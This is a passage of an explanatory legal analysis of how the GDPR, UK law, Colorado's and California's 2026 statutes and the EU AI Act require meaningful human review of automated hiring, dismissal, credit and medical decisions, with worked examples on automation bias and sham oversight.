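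The judgment extends fairly naturally to a software company that scores CVs for employers, who then reject nearly everyone with a low score. Its application is less clear when an employer builds and runs its own tool. The worry about missing information is weaker there, because one organisation holds both the score and the method. The worry about evasion is just as strong, because a manager who follows the tool without thinking gives applicants no more protection than a bank clerk who does the same.

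*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, clarified what people gain when a court finds that a decision was automated. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which balances the two sides' interests.

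### Uber, Ola and symbolic involvement

Nobody in the SCHUFA case claimed that a human had calculated the score, but Uber claimed that humans had decided to deactivate the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it accused of fraud. Its software had flagged suspicious activity, and Uber said that a specialist risk team had then examined the cases. A court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, accepted Uber's account in 2021.

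The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, so the judges could not conclude that the employees had made a real assessment. The decisions therefore fell under Article 22, and Uber had to explain them to the drivers. Six months later, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not explaining them adequately.

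The ruling is most useful for requiring Uber to supply the evidence. A driver in London cannot know whether somebody in another country studied his trips for 20 minutes or just clicked a button. If he had to prove that no real review took place, he would lose even when none had.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's software assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and used both in allocating rides. The court treated this as automated decision-making that Ola had to explain. A profile that affects every ride offer can determine how much a driver earns, even though no single ride matters much.

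These judgments identify sham involvement more clearly than they describe what would have been enough. If an Uber employee had phoned the driver, compared his explanation with the trip records and been free to restore his access, the decision would almost certainly have counted as human. A harder case is a trained investigator who spends ten minutes on the file but sees only the trips that the software marked as suspicious. She has authority, competence and perhaps enough time, but she lacks information, since the unmarked trips might show that the driver's pattern was normal for the airport where he worked. Her review would probably fail the 2018 guidelines, which call for considering all relevant data, but a company could present her as the kind of qualified employee that Uber failed to produce.

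### The United Kingdom allows automation with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Their safeguards have been in force since February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute what the European authorities had said in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. The article does not list the qualities a reviewer needs. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so a minister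 could later settle whether a brief check of a ranked list counts.

The larger change concerns significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies. British law generally allows them, but keeps strict conditions for those that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. For the rest, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

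Privacy campaigners can fairly object that this moves the work from the organisation to the individual. Rejected applicants must read the notice, understand it and ask for a human, and many will apply elsewhere instead. But the change also gives employers less reason to pretend that a human decided. In the EU, an employer might use a sham reviewer to hide a decision that would otherwise be illegal. In Britain, an employer can usually admit that software decided and provide the safeguards, so inventing a reviewer would only spare it from providing them.

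### Colorado asks whether the machine mattered

European and British law starts from whether a human took a real part in a decision, whereas Colorado legislators started from the machine's influence on it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of Senate Bill 26-189, the governor signed the act on 14 May 2026 and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. The act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, and replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect.

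The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system is used to "materially influence" one of these decisions. In the Senate's version of 6 May, this means that the output must be a "non-de minimis factor", or more than trivial, and must affect the outcome. The bill lists constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as ways of affecting the outcome, and it excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

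This definition applies even when a manager signs off. If she reads the top 30 files on a ranked list of 200, the ranking has influenced the outcome for the other 170, even if she makes every final choice herself. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected that this threshold is much lower than that of California's privacy rules, which apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It warned that the broad wording could disrupt routine business and employment operations. That is a real drawback, but a higher threshold would bring back the problem of the manager who clicks "confirm".

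The Senate's text gives employers another way to avoid the act, because it excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. Suppose a chatbot reduces each CV to three lines and omits that one applicant once ran a department. The manager reads the summary and rejects her. The employer could argue that the act does not apply because the tool gave no score or recommendation, even though the omission decided the outcome. However, a related exclusion covers summaries only where the system makes no inference that materially influences the decision, so the applicant's lawyer could reply that choosing what to leave out was itself an inference about her.

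Once the act applies, the company that developed the tool must give the employer, or "deployer", instructions for human review and documents about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limits. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the result is adverse, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant may ask to correct inaccurate personal data and request "meaningful human review", though the Senate's text requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

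That text sets several conditions for the review. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

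Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, a law firm's summary of the signed act, lists the same elements. The requirement for primary evidence is the most demanding in practice. A reviewer who only rereads the score and its explanation has not done the review, because she has not looked at the CV, the work samples or the references. The ban on defaulting is harder to enforce, because the file looks the same whether a reviewer agreed with the machine after examining everything carefully or without opening the CV.

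### What Colorado's attorney general presumes

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules under the act on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the rules' central provision. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it includes a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or while deciding.

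An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists several kinds:

- The person independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

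The first four come close to the general definition of meaningful involvement. Including time is important because the statutory conditions for a later review do not mention it. A manager who has 40 minutes to assess 80 applicants may have authority, training and every CV on her screen, but she can spend only 30 seconds on each person.

In a hiring example from Colorado's rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The rules presume that the tool materially influenced her decision because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut this if she can prove the rest of her review. She cannot rebut it if she hires the person at the top of the list without looking at anything else. If the presumption is rebutted, the act's duties do not apply to the decision. Human involvement can therefore still take a decision outside the law, but the employer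 has to prove that the involvement was real.

The role of the last kind of evidence, a decision that goes against the output, has changed since the first draft. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* describes the August version, in which the presumption applied only if the output matched the final outcome. The adopted rules instead list disagreement as evidence that can help rebut the presumption. This makes it harder for an employer to escape the presumption just by departing from the tool, but it may still reward the wrong behaviour. An employer could encourage managers to reject a few recommendations each month to have something to show the state. Overrides can also be mistakes, as nine of the reviewer's 12 were in the earlier example of 100 decisions.

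A more basic problem is that effort doesn't prove independence. A manager can read every work sample and still read them differently because she already knows the scores. In the 528-person experiment described earlier, participants could see the applicants' details and still moved towards a biased recommendation. The rules would assess independence better if they gave more weight to a judgement that the manager recorded before she saw the score.

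Business groups object for a different reason. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) urged the attorney general in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption to the standard in the statute. The Chamber has a point that seeing a score is not the same as being influenced by it. But only the employer knows what its manager did, which is a good reason to expect the employer to provide the evidence, as it was with Uber.

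### Deadlines and the person who reviews

A rejected applicant who asks for more information about the tool must receive it within 15 days, Staney reports. If she asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Under the rules, AI "may not assist" in the review.

That ban prevents the most obvious abuse, in which the reviewer asks the same tool whether its answer was right. It also prevents some useful checks, such as using a different program to find out whether the first had misread a scanned certificate. The reviewer could still look at the certificate herself, so the loss is small for a single application, but it could be considerable for someone reviewing thousands of pages of records about one decision.

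Time is a bigger problem for the applicant. Say she learns of her rejection three weeks after the decision, asks for a review the next day and receives the result 45 days later. By then the employer may have filled the post. The act gives her a chance of reconsideration, but this helps someone seeking a loan or an insurance policy much more than someone seeking a job that another person has already started. To make the right useful, an employer could hold the review before making an offer, or consider her for the next vacancy.

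### Whether Colorado can enforce its act yet

The attorney general had adopted the rules, but they were not yet final when Staney described them on 3 December 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, employers normally have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general takes action, unless they violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

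A federal court order has also put enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law on hold. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued the order on 27 April, after xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. The order protects companies from investigation and penalties for any alleged violation up to the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

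Senators introduced the replacement bill four days after that order, so Chung was dealing with a law that Colorado has since rewritten. But Staney describes the pause as applying to the new act. If it does, and the court has not ruled by then, the act's duties would begin on 1 January 2027 but nobody could enforce them, and an employer that ignored them in early January could escape any penalty for those weeks.

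Even without the pause, enforcement may start gently. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw complained that the promise does not bind the attorney general later and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around, and asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. Applicants could object that the promise is too lenient, since an employer whose managers carelessly never open the files may not be committing an egregious or intentional violation.

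### California requires corroboration before dismissal

California's SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies "primarily" on the output, a human must find other information that corroborates it.

In a warehouse where software scores workers on how many items they pack per hour, a manager who dismisses someone only because of a low score has relied solely on the system. Adding the note "performance below standard" should not change this, because the note only repeats the score in words. If the manager watches the worker for two shifts, checks that his scanner was working and talks to his supervisor, she may still rely primarily on the score, but she now has evidence of her own. If she dismisses him because three colleagues saw him steal, a low score in the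 same file is neither the sole nor the primary reason.

The intermediate category improves on simply testing whether a human took part. If the rule covered only decisions based "solely" on a score, an employer could avoid it by adding one minor consideration to a decision that the score had effectively determined. In California, that employer would still be relying primarily on the score and so would need corroboration. Some employers will presumably argue that the score was only one factor among many. The dispute would then be about how much weight the human gave the score, which is the same problem that "draws strongly" creates in Europe.

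Asking a reviewer to "corroborate" a low score also directs her to look for support for it. She may find the two late arrivals that fit the score and overlook the broken scanner that explains it. Evidence from the same source as the score should not count as corroboration. If a faulty scanner missed a third of the worker's items, a weekly report from that scanner would match the daily score and be just as wrong. A careful reviewer would look for evidence that could contradict the score, and treat the score as corroborated only if she found none.

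SB 947 is separate from California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, whose duties also begin on 1 January 2027. Those regulations cover hiring as well as dismissal, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the thresholds in California's regulations and Colorado's act as vastly different. It also notes that many systems may fall outside California's regulations because those rules apply only to certain businesses.

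### Two people under four laws

Suppose software ranks an applicant 140th of 200. The manager reads the top 30 files, invites five people and rejects everyone else with one click, so nobody has opened this applicant's CV. In a second case, a warehouse worker's productivity score stays below a threshold for three weeks because the worker's scanner keeps failing. The software drafts a dismissal letter, and a manager signs it after looking at the score for a minute.

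| Law | Rejected applicant | Dismissed worker | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Probably covered. Unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably covered, because the approval was symbolic. Unlawful unless an exception applies | Before the decision, assess all relevant data with real power to change the result. If an exception applies, reconsider on request |
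| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Probably covered. Generally lawful with safeguards | Probably covered. Generally lawful with safeguards | Intervene on request, after the person has had a chance to put their case |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered if he was an employee | On request, examine the primary evidence without AI assistance and without defaulting to the score, within 45 days |
| California: SB 947 | Not covered, because this is not discipline or dismissal | Covered. Dismissal on the score alone is unlawful | Before dismissal, find information beyond the score that corroborates it |

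The applicant can argue that the law requires human involvement in the decision about him, and that there was none. The manager spent a whole day on the vacancy, but she spent it on other people's files. The employer's best reply is that choosing whom to interview was a single decision about all 200 applicants, and that she took a real part in it. That reply is hard to accept, because it would mean that reading one CV carefully could make the rejection of 199 other people a human decision.

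Colorado law covers him for a different reason. Its rules presume that a ranking influenced the decision when the employer reviews the person's rank. That presumption may not apply here, because the manager may never have scrolled down to him at line 140. The statutory definition still covers his case, because the ranking limited which files she read. She also could not rebut a presumption of influence, since she looked at no other information about him.

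For the worker, the important difference is when the review happens. In California, a manager has to look for other evidence before she dismisses him, and checking his equipment or talking to his supervisor might reveal the broken scanner while he still has a job. In Britain and Colorado, an employer can dismiss him first and review the case when he asks, by which time he may have missed a month's rent. If he was self-employed, as many delivery drivers are, Colorado's act may not help him, because its definition of employment requires an actual or prospective employer-employee relationship. The GDPR protects people whatever their employment status, which is why Uber's drivers could use it.

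Now suppose the manager had opened the applicant's CV, read it for five minutes and rejected him because he lacked a licence that the job required. Under EU and British law the decision would very probably count as human, so these rights would not apply. In Colorado the presumption would still apply if she had seen his rank, and the employer would need a record of what she read and why she rejected him. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk hiring tools, even when a person makes every final decision.

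## The oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The GDPR and the laws of Britain, Colorado and California protect individuals from particular decisions. The EU AI Act of 2024 applies earlier and follows the model of product safety law. It regulates how companies design risky AI systems and how the organisations using them staff human oversight, whether or not anyone contests a result.

The oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and asylum. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need approval from an outside body under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

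### What the provider must design

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse arguably includes over-reliance. If a company sells a ranking as advice but can foresee that busy managers will treat it as the decision, it should account for that in the system's design.

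The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or both. For example, the maker of a CV tool could hide each applicant's rank until the manager has entered her own score, or instruct employers to have managers write down their view first. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

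The deployer's overseers must then be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

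Overriding a system corrects a single output, while stopping it is for faults that affect many. A manager who interviews the applicant a hiring tool ranked 140th has overridden the tool. If she discovers that it gives every applicant with a foreign diploma a score of zero, she needs to stop it. The stop must be safe, because switching a machine off can also hurt people. A hiring tool can leave its letters unsent, but software that adjusts a patient's ventilator has to fall back to a fixed setting and alert a nurse.

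Article 14 mainly secures one of the four claims within the human dominance principle, the power to intervene. It reserves no decisions for humans, and in all but one field, it does not require anyone to look at a case before the system's output takes effect. Under Article 14, a benefits agency could let a high-risk system decide claims as long as officials could monitor it, stop it and reverse its results, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that an organisation can meet all its oversight duties and still make an automated decision in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment, because the test in that judgment is how far the machine determined the outcome.

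### Two people to confirm a face match

The exception is remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover face unlock on a phone, which only checks that a person is who they claim to be.

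Suppose a stadium's system wrongly matches 100 visitors to a list of banned fans, and each of two guards would wrongly confirm 20 of those matches. If the guards' errors are independent, both will confirm only about four. But requiring both guards to agree also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each guard wrongly rejects 10% of the correct matches, together they will reject 19%.

The guards' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the software picks out lookalikes and a face that fools one guard may well fool the other. Their errors will overlap even more if the second guard can see that the first has clicked "confirm". The requirement to verify matches "separately" should prevent this, but the same lookalike could still fool both guards.

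The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply there if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so one person's check may be enough in some areas where someone could lose their liberty over a wrong match. Article 26 adds a narrower protection when police search recorded footage. They may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

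### What the deployer must provide

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This resembles the previous section's definition of meaningful involvement, but does not mention time. "Support" could include enough time to check each output, but the Act does not specify this, and the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

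Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider (or distributor) and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists all the duties, including telling workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

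A separate duty in Article 4, on "AI literacy", became weaker in 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This change should not permit untrained overseers, because Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

### A diagnostic tool in a hospital

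Consider software that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist, who writes the final report. It is a medical device that needs outside approval, so it is high-risk. The Act does not prescribe exact measures for such a tool, but the provider and the hospital could reasonably meet Articles 14 and 26 like this:

| The radiologist must be able to | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | State that it is less accurate after lung surgery, and show a warning on those scans | Train radiologists on the limits, and use the tool only on suitable scans |
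| Stay aware of automation bias | Test whether radiologists overlook tumours that the tool has missed, and improve the display if they do | Explain the risk, and follow any instruction to read the scan before seeing the marks |
| Interpret the output | Make clear that "no finding" does not mean healthy lungs | Check that radiologists understand the scores |
| Override it | Let them delete marks, add their own and correct a signed report | Let them disagree without asking a manager |
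| Stop it | Send unread scans back to the ordinary queue | Decide who may stop the tool, and keep enough staff to work without it |

The hospital's duties continue after the training. Suppose it replaces a scanner and the tool starts marking half as many tumours. As far as the hospital controls the images going into the tool, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative for the tool's purpose. If the drop suggests a risk to patients, the hospital must suspend the tool and report the problem. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

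The duty in Article 26 to inform people covers the uses listed in Annex III. An employer therefore has to tell a job applicant that a high-risk system is helping to decide on the application. Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell patients about the tool, so they have to rely on other laws for similar information.

The Act is least clear when the hospital uses the tool to save money. Suppose radiologists had six minutes for each scan before the hospital bought the software and have three afterwards. They are qualified and trained, and they have authority to reject any mark the software makes, but they no longer have time to search the rest of the image. The better reading is that the hospital has not given them "the necessary support", because Article 14 requires effective oversight and radiologists cannot oversee the tool effectively without time to find what it missed. The hospital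 could argue that it is free to organise its own staff, and no court has yet settled the point.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to cover hiring tools and the other Annex III uses from August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them that July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as the hospital's diagnostic tool. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

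The wording of Article 14 did not change. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, marks no passages as amended. But the Omnibus could narrow the article's reach. The amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit some provider duties, including those in Article 14, for products whose own safety laws give equal or greater protection. Medical devices could qualify. The duties that the Commission may limit do not include Article 26, so the hospital would keep its obligations even if the provider's became lighter.

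Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of a model, including those sold later. A private hospital could buy the diagnostic tool in 2030 and have no oversight duties under the Act, provided that the company first sold that model before August 2028 and has not significantly changed it. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include tools for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch products early and then avoid redesigning them, even if a redesign would make them easier to oversee. Since most AI software needs regular updates, providers and regulators will probably argue about which changes are significant.

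Voluntary technical standards will fill in much of the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The first standard to reach that stage covers quality management, meaning how a provider manages its own organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the two European standards bodies had published the standard, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN published the German edition of that draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August, and the public could comment until 7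 October.

Comments on the draft oversight standard may not affect its first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency measure that lets the two bodies skip the final vote on an AI standard if the public consultation goes well, and leave any comments for the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, providers will get guidance sooner, but the first edition could contain flaws that experts have already pointed out.

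### Awareness without better working conditions

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They mainly criticize it for requiring the provider only to make awareness of the bias possible. Psychologists have linked automation bias to the way a screen presents information, and to tiredness, workload, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for the result. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors, and Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias.

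A provider could therefore conclude that it only has to notify users of the risk. It could print "Beware of over-relying on this system" above each scan and do nothing more, even if the hospital gives radiologists three minutes per patient. The section on why people follow a machine that is wrong covers what such warnings achieve.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and investigators can seldom tell from one bad decision whether automation bias caused it. They would need to examine many decisions and know the right answers. In an example the two scholars discuss, a provider of hiring software treats a result as unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who lets that result stand may have trusted the tool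 too much, or may have reasonably decided that the numbers were too small to prove anything, since picking one more woman would have made the rates equal.

A further problem is that the Act names over-reliance but not the opposite error, rejecting correct output. A provider worried about fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, might design a system that encourages people to reject its output. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, suppose a strong warning led the reviewer to follow five of the machine's ten wrong outputs instead of seven, but to reject 12 of its 90 right ones instead of nine. Her over-reliance would fall from 70% to 50%, but her total errors would rise from 16 to 17. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may be deliberate, and that legislators would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines take over decisions.

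The awareness clause, however, is only one part of Article 14. The article first requires a design that people can effectively oversee, including "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and a warning that changes nothing does not make oversight effective. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves favour this reading. The Act also lets a provider set limits on how the deployer's staff work. If the instructions for use limit how many scans a radiologist should check in an hour, Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow them.

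The draft standard supports this reply. According to DIN's contents list, it has clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for the bias, overload, and how quickly a person has to react. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that standards refer to current research on the bias, and thought regulators were unlikely to want to require tests of every high-risk system.

Proof is also easier if an authority examines what the provider did before selling the tool instead of what a radiologist was thinking. A provider could ask 30 radiologists to read scans with confirmed diagnoses, some with the tool and some without, and count the tumours they missed each way. An authority could fault a provider that had never checked, or that had found a serious problem and left the display unchanged, just as a food inspector can fault a restaurant for a warm fridge without finding a customer who fell ill. Such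 testing works well in medicine, where a biopsy can settle the diagnosis, but less well in hiring or in court.

The reply is weaker on working conditions. The draft standard is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market, so it may have little effect on a hospital's staffing. Providers can write workload limits into their instructions, but they have a commercial reason not to. Hospitals often buy such tools to get through more scans, so a competitor's tool without a limit would look cheaper to run.

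A provider can also avoid these duties by declaring that a system for an Annex III use is not high-risk. It may do so, for instance, if the system only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and is not meant to influence that assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may still defer to such a tool, and that no authority has to approve the provider's judgement in advance. However, the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so it should not cover a tool that scores job applicants.

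### Twelve false assumptions about oversight

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a list of 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight in September 2025. The list is a useful test of how much the AI Act's requirements can achieve, although the EDPS was not interpreting the Act.

Designers may assume that a system will operate only in the conditions they planned for, and that it will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. But the system may not recognise that a case is unusual. The chest-scan tool might score a child's lungs with the same confidence as an adult's, so a safeguard that blocks unsuitable scans is more useful than a warning in the manual.

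Others concern how people and machines work together. According to the EDPS, it is wrong to assume that:

- automation leaves human judgement unaffected
- a decision is not automated if a human supervises it
- overseers have real authority to decide
- a human and a machine together do better than either alone
- overseers have workable ways to override the system
- explanations of the system's output improve oversight
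- oversight can make up for a defective system

The EDPS's example from Poland best shows the difference between authority on paper and authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override its choice, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An "override" button would have met the wording of Article 14 without helping these advisers. Article 26 is more useful here because it requires overseers to have authority, which a manager takes away by forbidding overrides.

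The remaining assumptions are that overseers know what to do, can do it and want to do it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the test driver supervising it was watching a television show on her phone. She had the power to brake, but Uber had given her a job that was mostly waiting, and investigators criticised the company for doing too little to keep her attention on the road.

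Motivation is the hardest of these for the Act to regulate. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Officials were supposed to check the notices, but many sent them without proper review because managers set volume targets. The EDPS argues that these officials had the power and understanding to override the system and lacked only the incentive. Articles 14 and 26 provide for competence, training, authority and support, but do not mention targets, pay or promotion. A regulator could treat a quota that penalizes careful checking as a failure of "support", though that stretches the word's meaning.

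The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard, override, reverse or stop a high-risk system, but it does not specify when they should. The EDPS found that many organisations also fail to give their staff clear rules on this, so a radiologist who disagrees with an AI tool may not know whether she is free to overrule it, obliged to, or expected to ask someone else first.

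## When a human may, must or must not override the machine

If a radiologist "can" override her software, that may mean that she is able to, that she has permission to, that she has a duty to in some cases, or that nobody will penalise her for it. A button for deleting marks she disagrees with gives her only the ability. A hospital that wants her to use her judgement needs to provide all four, but it can easily provide one and assume it has dealt with the rest.

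### Four meanings of "can override"

An airline pilot in Europe can physically descend when the collision-avoidance system signals a climb, because she still controls the aircraft. But she is not ordinarily permitted to do so, let alone required to, and she could lose her licence for it.

A housing officer may have the opposite problem of being allowed to override the software but unable to do so. The law lets her move a family up the waiting list for exceptional reasons, but her software calculates each family's points and has no field for exceptions. Nothing obliges her to favour any particular family, and her manager may mark her down for the delay if she asks the IT department to change the figure.

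A duty to override is harder to find on its own, since a law cannot sensibly require an act that it also forbids. But an employer can forbid what a law or professional code requires. Suppose a pharmacist must refuse any prescription she knows to be dangerous, while her company tells staff to dispense whatever the checking software clears. By the time she spots a lethal dose, a robot has put the packet in a collection locker that she cannot open. She has a duty to withhold the drug, but the company has given her no permission, means or protection.

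Staff can also be protected from punishment for overriding a machine without having the power to override it. A delivery company could promise never to discipline staff for reversing the software's decision to suspend a courier, even though only the software's supplier can reverse it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, is unusual in giving those who oversee automated decisions both authority and protection. The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes its requirement that overseers have the authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) says overseers also have special protection from adverse treatment, and Linklaters' *Platform Work Directive Saying goodbye to bogus self employment and AI bosses* notes that this includes protection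 from dismissal. The EU AI Act gives overseers authority but no such protection. The directive requires the platform to correct, within two weeks, a decision that infringes a worker's rights, but it leaves the individual reviewer to work out which decisions to reverse.

### English law and the duty to think independently

Long before officials began using AI tools, English judges developed two rules that require officials to think for themselves.

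When Parliament gives an official a choice, the rule against fettering discretion allows the official to adopt a general policy but requires them to remain willing to make exceptions. In the leading case, *British Oxygen* (1971), the government could give companies grants for equipment but had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The company lost its case because officials had carefully considered its arguments before applying the policy.

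The Home Office broke this rule in a case that involved no machine, *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Court of Appeal, 2025). Jeanell Hippolyte had applied to settle in Britain under a scheme for long-resident Commonwealth citizens and their children, but she had not lived there continuously. The Home Office said it was not appropriate to use its discretion "as mandatory requirements have not been met". The discretion existed for people who did not meet the requirements, so the court held that the Home Office had failed to exercise it. Officials may still refuse her application after considering it properly.

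The legal mistake would have been the same if the letter had given "a score below 60" as the reason. The law firm Capsticks makes this connection in *Discretion restated* (2026) and warns public bodies against a "computer says no" approach as they automate more decisions.

An official can follow a tool's recommendation 500 times in a row without breaking the rule, as long as he was ready to depart from it each time. The Court of Appeal repeated that a policy may even be worded in absolute terms if officials are in fact willing to consider exceptions. This makes sense, but it makes a breach hard to prove, because few officials will put their unwillingness in writing as plainly as the Home Office did.

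*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, considers how the rule might apply to AI. If the law gives a named person a discretion, it may be unlawful to let software exercise it without that person's oversight, and AI may have to remain an aid that raises "red flags" for an official to examine. Sales also gives a reason for officials not to override the tool. In some circumstances, people are entitled to have an application decided under the government's own policy. If a tool applies that policy correctly, an official who refuses an applicant because she dislikes the tone of his letter acts unlawfully.

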